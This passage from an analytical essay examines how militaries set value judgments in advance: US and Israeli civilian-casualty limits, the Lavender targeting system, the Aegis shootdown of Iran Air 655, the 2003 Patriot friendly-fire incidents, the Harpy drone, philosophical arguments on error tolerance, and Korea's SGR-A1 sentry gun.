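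Critics also doubt that the military checks its estimates against actual casualties. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official who now advises the Dutch organization PAX, told Defense Daily that because the United States had stopped investigating on the ground, it never compared expected deaths with actual ones. He also said that in 2003 his team had used old census figures for Iraq. A Pentagon spokesman said it was generally impractical to isolate one tool's effect because so many other things influence civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who helped write a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. He reported differences between predicted and actual harm and said the Pentagon needed statistics on how well its software performed.

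The spokesman's argument is reasonable if the question is how many lives the software saves. It is less convincing as a reason not to check the software's predictions, since that only requires counting the casualties after some of the strikes. Without such a check, a limit of five deaths might in practice allow ten or two. A weapon programmed with the same limit would have the same error.

### The cut-off value

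The American military called its casualty threshold the non-combatant and civilian casualty cut-off value (NCV). A Level 5 estimate no higher than the NCV counted as low. If planners could not reduce the estimate to the NCV even by restricting the time of the attack, it counted as high, and the strike needed approval from the secretary of defense or the president, unless they had delegated that authority.

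The rules of engagement for each operation set the casualty limit. In 2009 the manual left these limits to the secretary of defense and the president. By 2015 it also allowed the heads of regional commands to set their own if Washington had not. Different limits could therefore apply in the same war. The Joint Staff explained in its 2009 briefing that in Afghanistan, American aircraft followed American rules of engagement and allied aircraft followed others, so an aircraft's nationality could affect who had to approve a strike.

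The cut-off value did not determine whether a strike was lawful. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the procedure does not change a commander's legal rights or duties, and that it can accommodate policies stricter than the law, including those that respond to foreign partners' concerns. They also caution that the procedure should not be the only reason to delay an attack on a lawful target, and that other considerations may outweigh it.

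The fifth question therefore covers both whether the harm would be excessive and whether a more senior person must approve the strike. Comparing the estimate with the cut-off value settles only the matter of approval. The manual's section on Level 5 repeats the question but leaves out the words about excessive harm, so only the part about approval remains. A busy officer could easily treat a low estimate as an answer to both parts.

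### Where the number came from

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, traced the number's origin to a missed chance to kill a Taliban leader, rather than to a wish to protect civilians, in an account he gave Defense Daily. On October 7, 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan, he led a cell that operated armed Predator drones. One found a man his team identified as Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban, with four other people. Gersten thought the four were bodyguards, but a military lawyer in Florida said nobody could prove it, and the general in command had to let Omar go.

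A few months later, Gersten said, the regional command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, mainly so that commanders could answer lawyers and others who second-guessed them. If the limit had been six, the general could have replied that only four people were near Omar, and then fired.

The limit would have made the dispute about the four people irrelevant, because the strike would have been within it even if all four were civilians. By Gersten's account, the threshold began as a way to give commanders permission to strike. Gersten was only one participant, and he disliked the numbers and thought commanders should rely on their own training, so his testimony may exaggerate how much the lawyers mattered. But his explanation is plausible because drone video had allowed people thousands of miles away to join decisions that a commander or pilot used to make alone.

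### The numbers in Iraq and against Islamic State

The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders in the invasion of Iraq had needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They had proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he had approved all of them.

For Afghanistan, Gersten gave no overall figure but said the number depended on the target's importance, with 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. This sliding scale crudely builds military advantage into the limit. It resembles the suggestion that a tank-hunting weapon should accept more harm for a more valuable tank, except that an officer could still decide whether a particular low-level commander was worth attacking at all.

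According to Defense Daily, the civilian casualty limit for most targets in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria was zero during much of the Obama administration, until the military relaxed its rules in late 2016. The change may have been more gradual, because USA Today reported in April 2016 that commanders could already accept up to ten civilian casualties in some cases.

Gersten, by then a deputy commander in that campaign, described how officers exceeded the limit. If he needed authority for 14 or 15 casualties, he called Lloyd Austin, then head of the regional command, sometimes in the middle of the night. Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told Gersten to do what he thought best.

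Together with the figures from 2003, this suggests that referring a decision upward rarely changed it. Senior officials may have approved whatever reached them, as Gersten's account of Austin implies. Or officers may have forwarded only the strikes they could defend and dropped the others because they did not want to wake a four-star general for a doubtful target. In that case, the threshold would have prevented some strikes without anyone refusing them. The approval figures can't show which explanation is right, because they omit the requests that nobody made.

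### Why the Pentagon dropped it

The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had been neither effective nor useful. David Deptula, a retired general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, had argued that a limit of zero was far stricter than the law and prolonged the war against Islamic State, giving the group more time to commit atrocities. Garlasco had thought the cut-off served little purpose because nobody could trust the casualty estimate that planners compared with it.

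Other specialists on civilian harm wanted to keep the limit. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said that setting one forced officials to discuss, before they entered a war, how many civilian casualties were acceptable. Chris Woods, who directed the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians. His claim is plausible, but higher limits also tend to coincide with harder fighting in crowded cities, so the fighting itself may explain some of the difference.

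Later reforms did not publicly restore a numerical cut-off. In 2022 Austin, by then defense secretary, approved a plan for reducing civilian harm that covered training, planning, investigations and responses to victims, and in December 2023 the Pentagon issued a permanent instruction on the same subject. In 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon moved to close the offices responsible for this work, including a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence that Congress had written into law. That September Hegseth told senior officers that American forces would not fight under "stupid rules of engagement". At the start of 2026 the United States had no published casualty threshold, and the policies that had replaced it had much less support.

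### Referring a decision upward and settling it in advance

The American precedent supports part of Schmitt and Thurnher's argument. It shows that a government can choose a number before a battle and vary it with the target, that planners can compare an estimate with that number, and that armed forces found this practical for years. This counts against the objection that nobody can express any part of a proportionality judgment as a number.

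The American threshold determined which strikes a senior official had to consider. If the threshold was five and planners estimated that a strike on a weapons store would cause eight civilian casualties, the official could still approve it if the store was important enough. A weapon with a fixed limit of five would hold fire. This makes the weapon more cautious in one respect, since nobody can approve an exception.

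If the estimate was three, the American commander did not need higher approval, but he still had to decide whether destroying the store justified three casualties. He might have known that the enemy had already abandoned the area, or that another unit would capture the store by evening. A weapon with a limit of five would attack, because its limit would replace the judgment that the American system left to the commander for strikes below the approval threshold.

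Some versions of the tank proposal would let the weapon ask an operator for guidance. If it asked whenever an estimate exceeded the limit, it would resemble the American system for the more harmful strikes. It would still attack without further judgment below the limit, and most strikes would fall below it if the limit were at all generous. To match the American system fully, the weapon would have to ask about every strike that might hurt a civilian, so it would no longer be acting autonomously in those strikes.

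The commander who launches Schmitt and Thurnher's weapon judges a type of situation, whereas the officer who approved a strike under the American system considered one particular target. American practice is therefore good evidence that people can set a threshold in advance, but weak evidence that they can safely leave the rest of the decision to that threshold.

### The limits reported in Gaza

The Israeli case is closer to a limit that determines whether a strike is allowed. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Israel's military leadership issued an order at 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, hours after Hamas attacked. The order authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike and to attack the lowest-ranking fighters, who had not been a priority in earlier wars in Gaza. In those wars, officers had often approved a strike only if they expected no civilian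 harm. They could sometimes risk five civilians, and the limit rarely reached ten or more.

Yuval Abraham had reported similar figures in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter and had several times authorized more than 100 for a senior commander, such as the head of a battalion or brigade. The New York Times also found that officers occasionally received permission to endanger more than 100 civilians to kill a Hamas leader, if senior generals or political leaders agreed.

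| Target | Civilians reportedly allowed per strike |
|---|---|
| Junior fighter, earlier practice | usually none |
| Junior fighter, from October 2023 | 15 or 20 |
| Senior commander, from October 2023 | more than 100 on several occasions, with higher approval |

On paper, the Israeli arrangement also referred the most harmful strikes up the chain of command, but its threshold was much higher. An American officer needed Austin's permission for 15 expected civilian casualties, even during a campaign against a force that was holding cities, whereas a mid-ranking Israeli officer could accept 20 to kill one ordinary fighter. Abraham made the same comparison, using Gersten's interview.

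The Israeli limit is also far above the only figure Schmitt and Thurnher suggest, which is one civilian for a tank during intense fighting. A tank and a fighter are different targets, and each army's assessment of military advantage depends on its war, so the figures do not by themselves prove that the Israeli limit was unlawful. They do show that choosing a number in advance does not keep it low.

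The Israeli military acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed after October 7, and said it had consistently used lawful methods. A senior officer said the leadership had loosened the rules because it believed Israel's existence was in danger. In response to the earlier reports, the army had said it assessed the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually, and did not attack when the harm would be excessive.

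### Lavender and the 20-second check

Abraham's report was mainly about Lavender, a computer system that the Israeli army used to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender lists possible human targets, but people approved the strikes and aircraft crews or drone operators carried them out, so it is not an autonomous weapon. It is relevant because officers reportedly combined its lists with casualty limits their superiors had set in advance.

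According to the officers Abraham interviewed, Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people, although the total depended on the army's cutoff for treating someone as a fighter. Lowering the cutoff meant accepting more doubt, which produced more targets and more mistakes. Software could not determine how many mistakes were acceptable.

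The army reportedly checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90 percent were correct, and then allowed officers to rely on the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name Lavender had selected, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Finding the target's house and estimating how many others were inside were separate steps.

The error rate weakens the justification for the casualty limit, because allowing 20 deaths for a junior fighter depends on the target being a fighter. If one name in ten was wrong, and officers attacked wrongly and correctly listed people at the same rate, one attack in ten gained no military advantage from killing its intended target, but the limit would still have allowed up to 20 other people to die. An officer might notice such a mistake by examining the case carefully, but probably not in 20 seconds.

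The army disputed this description. It said it did not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal requirements.

Later reporting supports some of Abraham's claims more than others. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reviewed military records, and confirmed the limit of 20 and the much higher figures for Hamas leaders. The army's acknowledgment that it changed its rules also fits these findings. The evidence for the 20-second check comes from anonymous officers, who may have been describing only their own units during the busiest weeks.

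If their account is accurate, a person formally approved each strike but used very little judgment of his own. Software had proposed the target, and the leadership had already decided how many civilians could die. The officer compared the case with criteria that other people had set, which is roughly what Schmitt and Thurnher's weapon would do. Requiring human approval does not guarantee the kind of judgment that the American rules, at least as written, left to the commander.

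### Restraint, permission and revision

A civilian casualty limit can restrain officers or encourage them, depending partly on what they would have done without it. Officers fighting Islamic State under a limit of zero had to ask permission for strikes that the law might have allowed. In Gaza, a limit of 20 let officers approve strikes that they would previously have had to refer or reject. The order of October 7 also expanded the range of targets, so the higher limit cannot explain all the additional deaths, but it did make it much easier to attack ordinary fighters in their homes.

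A limit on each strike also does not limit the total number of civilians endangered. On October 8 the Israeli command issued another order under which strikes could together endanger up to 500 civilians a day. At 20 civilians per strike, that would allow 25 strikes a day. Israeli officials told the New York Times that the daily limit was a precaution. Schmitt, whom the newspaper consulted, warned that officers might treat it as a quota to fill. The army removed the limit on October 10, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they considered lawful.

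His warning also applies to a casualty limit for each strike. An officer who stays below an approved number can say that his superiors have accepted the harm, and he may be less inclined to consider whether the target justifies it. A weapon cannot become complacent in this way, but only because it does not make that judgment at all.

The two countries also differed in who chose the number and how much the public could learn about it. American presidents and defense secretaries had authority over the cut-off value, although they could delegate it. The procedure became public, but the specific numbers generally stayed in confidential rules of engagement. In Israel the military leadership set the limits by internal orders, and the public learned of them through journalists. In both countries the civilians at risk had no say, and outsiders had difficulty objecting to a number before the armed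 forces had used it.

Both armies revised their limits, sometimes quickly. The American limit went from 30 in the invasion of Iraq to zero for most targets against Islamic State, and rose again in 2016. Israel raised its limit within hours of an attack. According to the New York Times, it began to tighten some rules in November 2023, amid international criticism, and halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat. The speed of these changes is an argument for adjustable limits, because commanders could not have changed a number that a programmer had fixed years earlier. But with adjustable limits, a single order could also loosen the limit in every weapon that received it.

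An army needs to know what happened under an old limit to revise it sensibly. The New York Times found that Israel routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes. It also found that the army often estimated how many people were in a building from mobile phone use across the surrounding neighborhood, and sometimes attacked hours after it had last located the target. Garlasco had recommended phone data to Defense Daily as an improvement on old census figures, and it probably is if planners use it to learn who is in a particular place at that moment. But a neighborhood-wide estimate can miss a crowded building on a street that most people have left. An army that does not count the dead afterwards cannot discover this error, whether an officer or a weapon applied the limit.

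## Engagement rules set in advance in Aegis, Patriot and Harpy

The casualty limits in American and Israeli air strikes guided officers, but people still carried out each attack. Some weapons already in service apply criteria that people set beforehand and can then fire without anyone approving the shot. Most defend against attack from the air. Aegis is the radar and computer system that directs missiles on many American warships, Phalanx is a fast-firing gun that protects ships at close range, and Patriot is the US Army's main missile defense. Harpy, an Israeli drone that crashes into radars, is an offensive weapon. People who use these weapons seldom have to weigh civilian lives against military gain, but they do have to decide how certain a target's identification must be before the weapon fires. Aegis crews and Patriot crews have each shot down aircraft they would never knowingly have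 attacked.

### What a ship's crew decides beforehand

An incoming missile may leave a crew only seconds to respond, so the crew enters firing rules into the ship's computers in advance. The US Navy calls these rules "doctrine", and they can combine conditions on an object's speed, altitude, heading and position. The values are generally secret. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) covers the deadliest accident involving an Aegis ship, and the section for the doctrine is blank in the public version. Suppose a ship will fire at anything within 15 miles that is below 1,000 feet, faster than 500 knots and heading towards it.

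The speed condition excludes helicopters and light aircraft. The altitude condition protects airliners at cruising height, but not necessarily those that have just taken off. The heading condition excludes aircraft that will pass well clear, although an airliner may fly straight at a ship under its route. A crew could also exclude zones such as air corridors. But in his review of the investigation, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that corridors covered more than half of the Persian Gulf, and that an attacker would probably prefer to fly in one if it caused confusion.

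Each condition added to an engagement rule spares some harmless aircraft but gives attackers another way to avoid being fired on. How many conditions to set depends on how much danger sailors should accept to protect strangers. That is a value judgment, and the crew or its superiors make it before any aircraft appears.

More than two dozen armed forces use close-in weapons of the same class as Phalanx. Horowitz writes that an operator normally identifies each incoming missile or aircraft and fires at it. If there are too many, the operator can switch to an automatic mode, in which the computer picks the targets and fires. An override switch lets the operator stop it. The override is probably better at ending a mistaken series of shots than at preventing the first one, because a crew with time to check every target would not need the automatic mode. Crews can also keep the gun ready but block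 it from firing. On the day of the Iran Air disaster, one of the ship's two close-in guns was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on.

### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* put the death toll at 290. Captain Will Rogers, not the Aegis system, decided to fire. He was in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian boats and had first heard that the aircraft might be a threat about three minutes and forty seconds earlier.

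Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered. The tapes showed that the airliner had climbed steadily, reaching 13,500 feet by the time the missile hit, and had sent only a civilian identification code. The crew had reported an F-14 fighter that was descending and speeding up.

The first error was in identifying the airliner. A crew member selected it as it left Bandar Abbas, which is also a military airfield, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment kept interrogating the area around the airfield while the airliner flew away. The equipment probably picked up a military code from an aircraft on the ground. Several crew members were then convinced that they were tracking a fighter, and one began calling out a falling altitude although his own console should have shown it rising. Navy medical officers suggested that the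 cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress misread information so that it fits what they already believe. The large screens in front of the captain could not display current altitude, and the officer advising him did not check the console that could.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Whether a machine applying preset rules would have spared the airliner depends on the rules. Flight 655 was heading for the ship, had not answered repeated warnings and had come from an airfield that Iranian fighters used. A rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that came within ten miles without replying would have destroyed it, even with accurate data. Exempting climbing aircraft with civilian codes would have spared it, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and routes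 too.

After Flight 655 was shot down, Fogarty proposed a pre-set rule. He wanted the United States to tell Iran that American ships would presume an aircraft crossing the Gulf to be harmless only if it flew above 25,000 feet, with an exception for small aircraft and helicopters that announced themselves. Flight 655 was on a short trip and had clearance to climb only to 14,000 feet, so the rule would have treated it as suspect. Setting the threshold at 25,000 feet instead of 10,000 makes the Navy safer by placing a greater burden on airlines and their passengers. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, rejected the message to Iran because officials were already raising the matter through the International Civil Aviation Organization.

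The senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent had mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably had not been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. If Crowe was right, a better display might have changed little, and the doubt threshold mattered more. After an attack on the frigate USS Stark in 1987, new rules of engagement had emphasized that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. In the month before the accident, American ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. With that record, it was natural to assume that an aircraft that did not answer was hostile.

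The computers had the airliner's altitude right, but they may also have helped to mislead the captain. According to a later history, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the ship's computer first labeled the airliner as track 4474, then adopted another ship's number for it, 4131, and gave the old number to an American jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this mix-up involved 4474. His timeline includes an operator briefly selecting track 4474 when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, which fits the later account.

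### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, and could also defend themselves against missiles aimed at their radars. Each misclassification brought a friendly aircraft under a rule for attacking missiles.

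The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, often found too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified several failings. The electronic system for recognizing friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries had weak links to other radars and could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

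The Board thought this way of operating would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, producing about four false alarms. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, fewer than one alarm in 200 would have been false. With nine missiles, almost one in three would have been. With the same software and error rate, a crew could therefore reasonably trust every alarm during a heavy attack, but not when enemy missiles were so rare.

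The value judgment here was how many friendly aircraft to endanger in order to let fewer missiles through. Proportionality did not apply, because the victims were allied aircrew. But the judgment went out of date, much as a casualty limit can, because people had decided how far to rely on the software with one kind of war in mind and then used the system in another.

The crews were also poorly placed to notice. According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". The Defense Science Board sensibly recommended more operator oversight and control. But a report from CNAS (2017), a Washington research institute, drew on one specialist's more than 35 years of experience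 with Patriot to warn that the role left to people in an automated system can be hard to prepare for and to perform. To know when to trust the software, an operator needs information from another source, and an isolated battery had little.

### What a Harpy user settles at launch

Harpy searches for a target, whereas Aegis and Patriot wait for one to approach. T. X. Hammes, a defense researcher who favors autonomous weapons, writes in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (2023) that users program Harpy before launch to fly to an area and use electromagnetic sensors to hunt for a class of targets. It circles there until it detects a matching radar, then dives into the radar. More than ten countries operate Harpy.

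The user makes the whole value judgment when choosing the two settings. By choosing a class of radar signal, the user decides that any radar of that kind is worth destroying. That decision is easier to defend for a narrow class, such as the radar that guides one type of anti-aircraft missile, than for a broad one. By choosing the area, the user also accepts whatever harm an attack might do to people near any such radar there. Harpy doesn't estimate that harm. Horowitz points out that it will destroy a target radar whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school.

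This makes Harpy cruder than the tank-hunting weapon that Schmitt and Thurnher proposed, which would compare estimated harm with a limit. Suppose a mobile radar is equally likely to be at any of ten sites, nine in empty fields and one beside a school where an attack would kill 30 children. The ICRC's standard requires every possible strike to be lawful, so the user could not rely on the average toll of three. He could draw the area to exclude the school, launch at night when the school is empty, or use a different weapon. Once Harpy is searching with those two settings, it cannot distinguish a radar that the enemy has just driven up to the school from any other matching radar.

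*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024) makes a related point about anti-radiation missiles. These generally lock on to the strongest radio source in their field of view and cannot distinguish civilian sources from military ones. If such a missile hits a civilian transmitter, it has worked as expected, but someone has used it in the wrong place. The article calls this predictable misbehavior and blames the user. That is mostly fair, but it assumes that the user knows where the civilian transmitters are and that the enemy will not move its radars among them.

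### Why these cases are easier than cities and people

Setting value judgments in advance works best in air defense because the moral judgment hardly changes from one engagement to the next. A missile flying at a ship is as much a threat on the last day of a war as on the first, whereas the value of destroying a tank can fall sharply within hours. A missile also has nobody aboard who might surrender, and over open sea there are usually few civilians nearby. Some naval mines have the same advantages. Hammes gives the example of the American Captor mine, which entered service in 1979 and released a torpedo when its sensors confirmed that a designated target was in range.

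The accidents happened where some of these conditions did not hold. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Persian Gulf, and the U.S. Department of Defense said the Navy's tools for telling friend from foe were designed mainly for the open ocean. In Iraq, many friendly aircraft were in the air. Crowded surroundings can therefore make it hard to set engagement rules in advance, even for weapons that aim only at objects.

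Interceptor drones, which ram or shoot down other drones, share some of Phalanx's advantages because their targets have no crew. At sea there is no one below, but over a city the wreckage, and perhaps a live warhead, will land on something. Suppose an attack drone will cross a residential district on its way to a power station. Destroying it over the district endangers the residents, while waiting endangers the power station and everyone who depends on it. A crew could enter a rule against firing over the district, but whoever wrote that rule would have to weigh one group of civilians against another.

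Loitering munitions, the circling weapons that include Harpy, raise more difficulties when they attack vehicles or people. Hammes wrote in 2023 that many still needed an operator to select the target but were "essentially a software upgrade away from autonomy". He expected jamming in Ukraine to push both sides towards full autonomy, because a drone that needs no radio link is harder to stop. This explains well why armies want such weapons, but it is a weaker argument that the rules for using them will carry over, because recognizing a truck does not establish what it is doing or who is in the back.

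In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), the philosophers Simpson and Müller expected that within a decade autonomous weapons could recognize tanks and artillery by their heat and shape, and could patrol the border of eastern Ukraine to stop Russian armor. That use is fairly close to the easy cases. They also suggested attacking pickup trucks with heavy machine guns in areas where Islamic State operated, but conceded that fighters might use human shields and that the software would then need to calculate proportionality. That calculation raises all the difficulties of the tank proposal again, and weapons aimed at people on foot are harder still.

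### Who may have to bear the errors

No weapon will be free of error, and Simpson and Müller argue that the crucial moral question is whether the risk of error falls on people fairly. They were answering the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that nobody could properly take responsibility for a war crime by a highly autonomous weapon. He reasoned that the weapon's designers could not have predicted the crime, its commander did not order it, and nobody can punish a machine. Simpson and Müller reply that adults who arm child soldiers are responsible for what the children do, even though the children make some decisions themselves. They think the same is true of people who deploy nearly autonomous robots.

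For simpler machines, they borrow the idea of a "tolerance level", which is how reliable a system has to be. Society sets one for a bridge by considering what it costs to build, how useful it is, how bad a collapse would be and who would suffer. If a truck over the posted weight limit brings the bridge down, the driver is to blame. If the bridge falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the resources needed to make it strong enough were better used elsewhere.

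For weapons, public authorities would have to set the tolerance level and license each design after testing. Engineers would have to meet the standard, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions for which the standard was set. Simpson and Müller accept that such a standard might allow a weapon to attack, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Those deaths would be tragic, but if everyone had met the standard, nobody would be to blame.

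A single death could not show whether a weapon was within its tolerated error rate. Similarly, if a malaria drug may cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000, one hallucinating patient does not show that the drug is too dangerous. Somebody must therefore decide what to count errors against. In 2003, Patriot fired on nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so two of its 11 targets, or 18 percent, were wrong. Measured against about 41,000 sorties, the same two aircraft amount to one error in 20,500. Patriot would fail a standard of one error in 100 by the first measure and easily meet it by the second. The first measure matters more to someone deciding whether to trust an alarm, and the second to a pilot deciding whether to fly.

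Simpson and Müller set two conditions for fairness. The weapon must expose the other side's non-combatants to less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. They reject the view that an army may increase the danger to enemy civilians to protect its own soldiers.

They have to explain why it is fair for a country to remove its soldiers from danger while enemy civilians remain in it. To do so, they adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 will probably die.

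| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | none for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they were before, for the benefit of others. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everybody safer than before. Simpson and Müller think good autonomous weapons would resemble G, with the soldiers in the group that faces no risk and the enemy's civilians in the group whose risk falls.

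This works if every civilian's risk falls. But a weapon's mistakes may be concentrated on people who resemble its targets. Suppose weapons that hunt armed pickups halve civilian deaths overall, but often mistake a farmer's irrigation pipe for a gun barrel. Farmers who carry pipe might then be in more danger than they were from human pilots. In that case the policy would resemble F, and Simpson and Müller's own principle, that precautions must be justifiable to each person at risk, would rule it out. A regulator would have to check the risk to particular groups as well as the average.

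The comparison with an all-human force also depends on how often an army would fight. If a weapon halves the risk to civilians in each operation, but its owner carries out three times as many operations because no soldiers are in danger, the total risk rises by half. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that such weapons might make war too likely, but treat this as a separate objection. The objection seems to belong in their first condition, since civilians presumably care about their total chance of being killed.

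Testing would also be difficult. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon errs less than once in 20,000 encounters, a regulator would need about 60,000 independent trials with no errors. The results would apply only to conditions like those tested. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* rejects any single reliability score because reliability depends on the place, the task and the user. A license could still work if it specified those conditions, much as a bridge has a posted weight limit. Simpson and Müller consider air-to-air combat, underwater warfare, space and nearly uninhabited land the most promising settings.

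A more basic objection is that wrongful killing differs from an engineering failure. A bridge benefits the people who cross it and isn't aimed at anyone. When a weapon mistakes a farmer's truck for an enemy's, it subjects him to an attack its users meant for somebody else. Simpson and Müller discuss a version of this objection that Sparrow drew from Thomas Nagel, who held that violence against a person must be directed at him as a person and show some attitude towards him. They reply that ideas of respect depend partly on convention. Few people now think artillery is disrespectful, and Simpson and Müller expect robots to become just as familiar.

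Familiarity might well make people stop objecting, but it would not prove their objections wrong. The comparison with artillery is stronger, because gunners also kill people they never see, and anyone who accepts that needs a further reason to reject a machine with a lower error rate. The passengers of Flight 655 died after a human decision, and it is hard to see how that showed them more respect than a machine's decision would have. The human decision did leave someone to question afterwards, but the Pentagon found no culpable conduct, and the defense secretary withdrew a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the false altitude. Horowitz notes that nobody was personally held accountable for the Patriot malfunction either. On Simpson and Müller's account, it is justified to blame nobody only for errors that a proper standard would not have required people to prevent. If public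 authorities never set a standard for an autonomous weapon, they are to blame for the deaths that such a standard would have prevented.

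## The Korean border sentry gun and the authority to kill a person

Aegis and Patriot are meant to stop missiles and aircraft, whereas the SGR-A1 is a sentry gun meant to shoot people. The South Korean company Samsung Techwin developed it to guard the demilitarized zone (DMZ), the strip about four kilometers wide between North and South Korea. Hardly any civilians enter the zone, so a weapon there should be less likely to kill one than almost anywhere else. This makes the gun a good case for asking whether people may decide in advance to kill someone, even if a machine would then carry out the decision accurately.

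### What the gun detects

Velez-Green (2015), in *The Foreign Policy Essay*, describes the gun and defends it. It has three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and pattern-recognition software, and can spot a target up to two miles away by day and one mile away at night. It can call out a warning and recognize gestures of surrender, such as dropping a weapon and raising both hands. If the intruder does not surrender, the system can fire a light machine gun at targets up to 800 meters away.

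Kumagai's *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (2007) reports that the software distinguishes humans from animals and other objects, and that the robots might let the government shorten the two years of military service required of young men. The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border* reported from the unveiling that the robot could also fire rubber bullets. Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border* gave the gun a range of more than two miles, probably by confusing how far it can see with how far it can shoot.

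The sensors' reliability is less clear. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) reported that South Korea had halted a plan to replace some border guards with sensors and armed robots because, in a year-long test, the sensors failed to detect people trying to cross. Velez-Green writes that the SGR-A1 reportedly had its first test in the DMZ in 2010 and that several were reportedly operating by 2015. That roughly fits StrategyPage's *Korea* (2026), which dates the installation of unmanned machine-gun towers to sixteen years earlier.

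### Whether it can fire without approval

Velez-Green distinguishes two ways of supervising such a gun. With a human "in the loop", the gun alerts an operator and waits for a command to fire. With a human "on the loop", the gun can select and shoot a target by itself, but a nearby operator can switch it off. Only the second kind of gun is an autonomous weapon system under the standard definition, and people disagree about which kind the SGR-A1 is.

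Samsung has said that a person must approve every shot. In 2007 it told Popular Science that someone has to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman said that the robots "cannot automatically fire". Human Rights Watch (2012) accepted this description, saying that the gun fires if a human grants the command and calling it a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon.

Velez-Green counters that Ronald Arkin, several news outlets and a California Polytechnic State University report for the US Navy's research office all describe the gun as having an automatic mode. He also cites the leader of the Samsung team that built it, who said in 2007 that a human "should" make the ultimate decision about shooting. Velez-Green infers that the robot must be able to make that decision. The inference is weak because an engineer could say the same about a gun he had deliberately built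 without an automatic mode. The other reports may partly repeat one another. But Velez-Green is right that Samsung's denials prove little either, since the company had received bad publicity for putting killer robots on the border. The gun may have an automatic mode that the army keeps switched off.

An operator would usually have time to decide about a single intruder. At night the sensors can detect him a mile away, so he has to cover about 800 meters before he is within the gun's range. At a run of four meters per second, that takes 200 seconds. By day, when the sensors can detect him from farther away, it would take ten minutes. Hills and trees would often shorten these times, but the operator would still have far longer than a ship's crew may have against a missile.

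Velez-Green's case for automatic fire therefore depends on larger attacks. If waves of soldiers attacked at several points, an operator watching several guns could not approve each shot quickly enough, and Seoul is only 35 miles from the border. He argues that automatic guns would help deter such an attack by making it more likely to fail. This is plausible, but South Korea denies having an automatic mode, so the mode can deter North Korea only if the North does not believe the denial.

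### Treating everyone in the zone as an enemy

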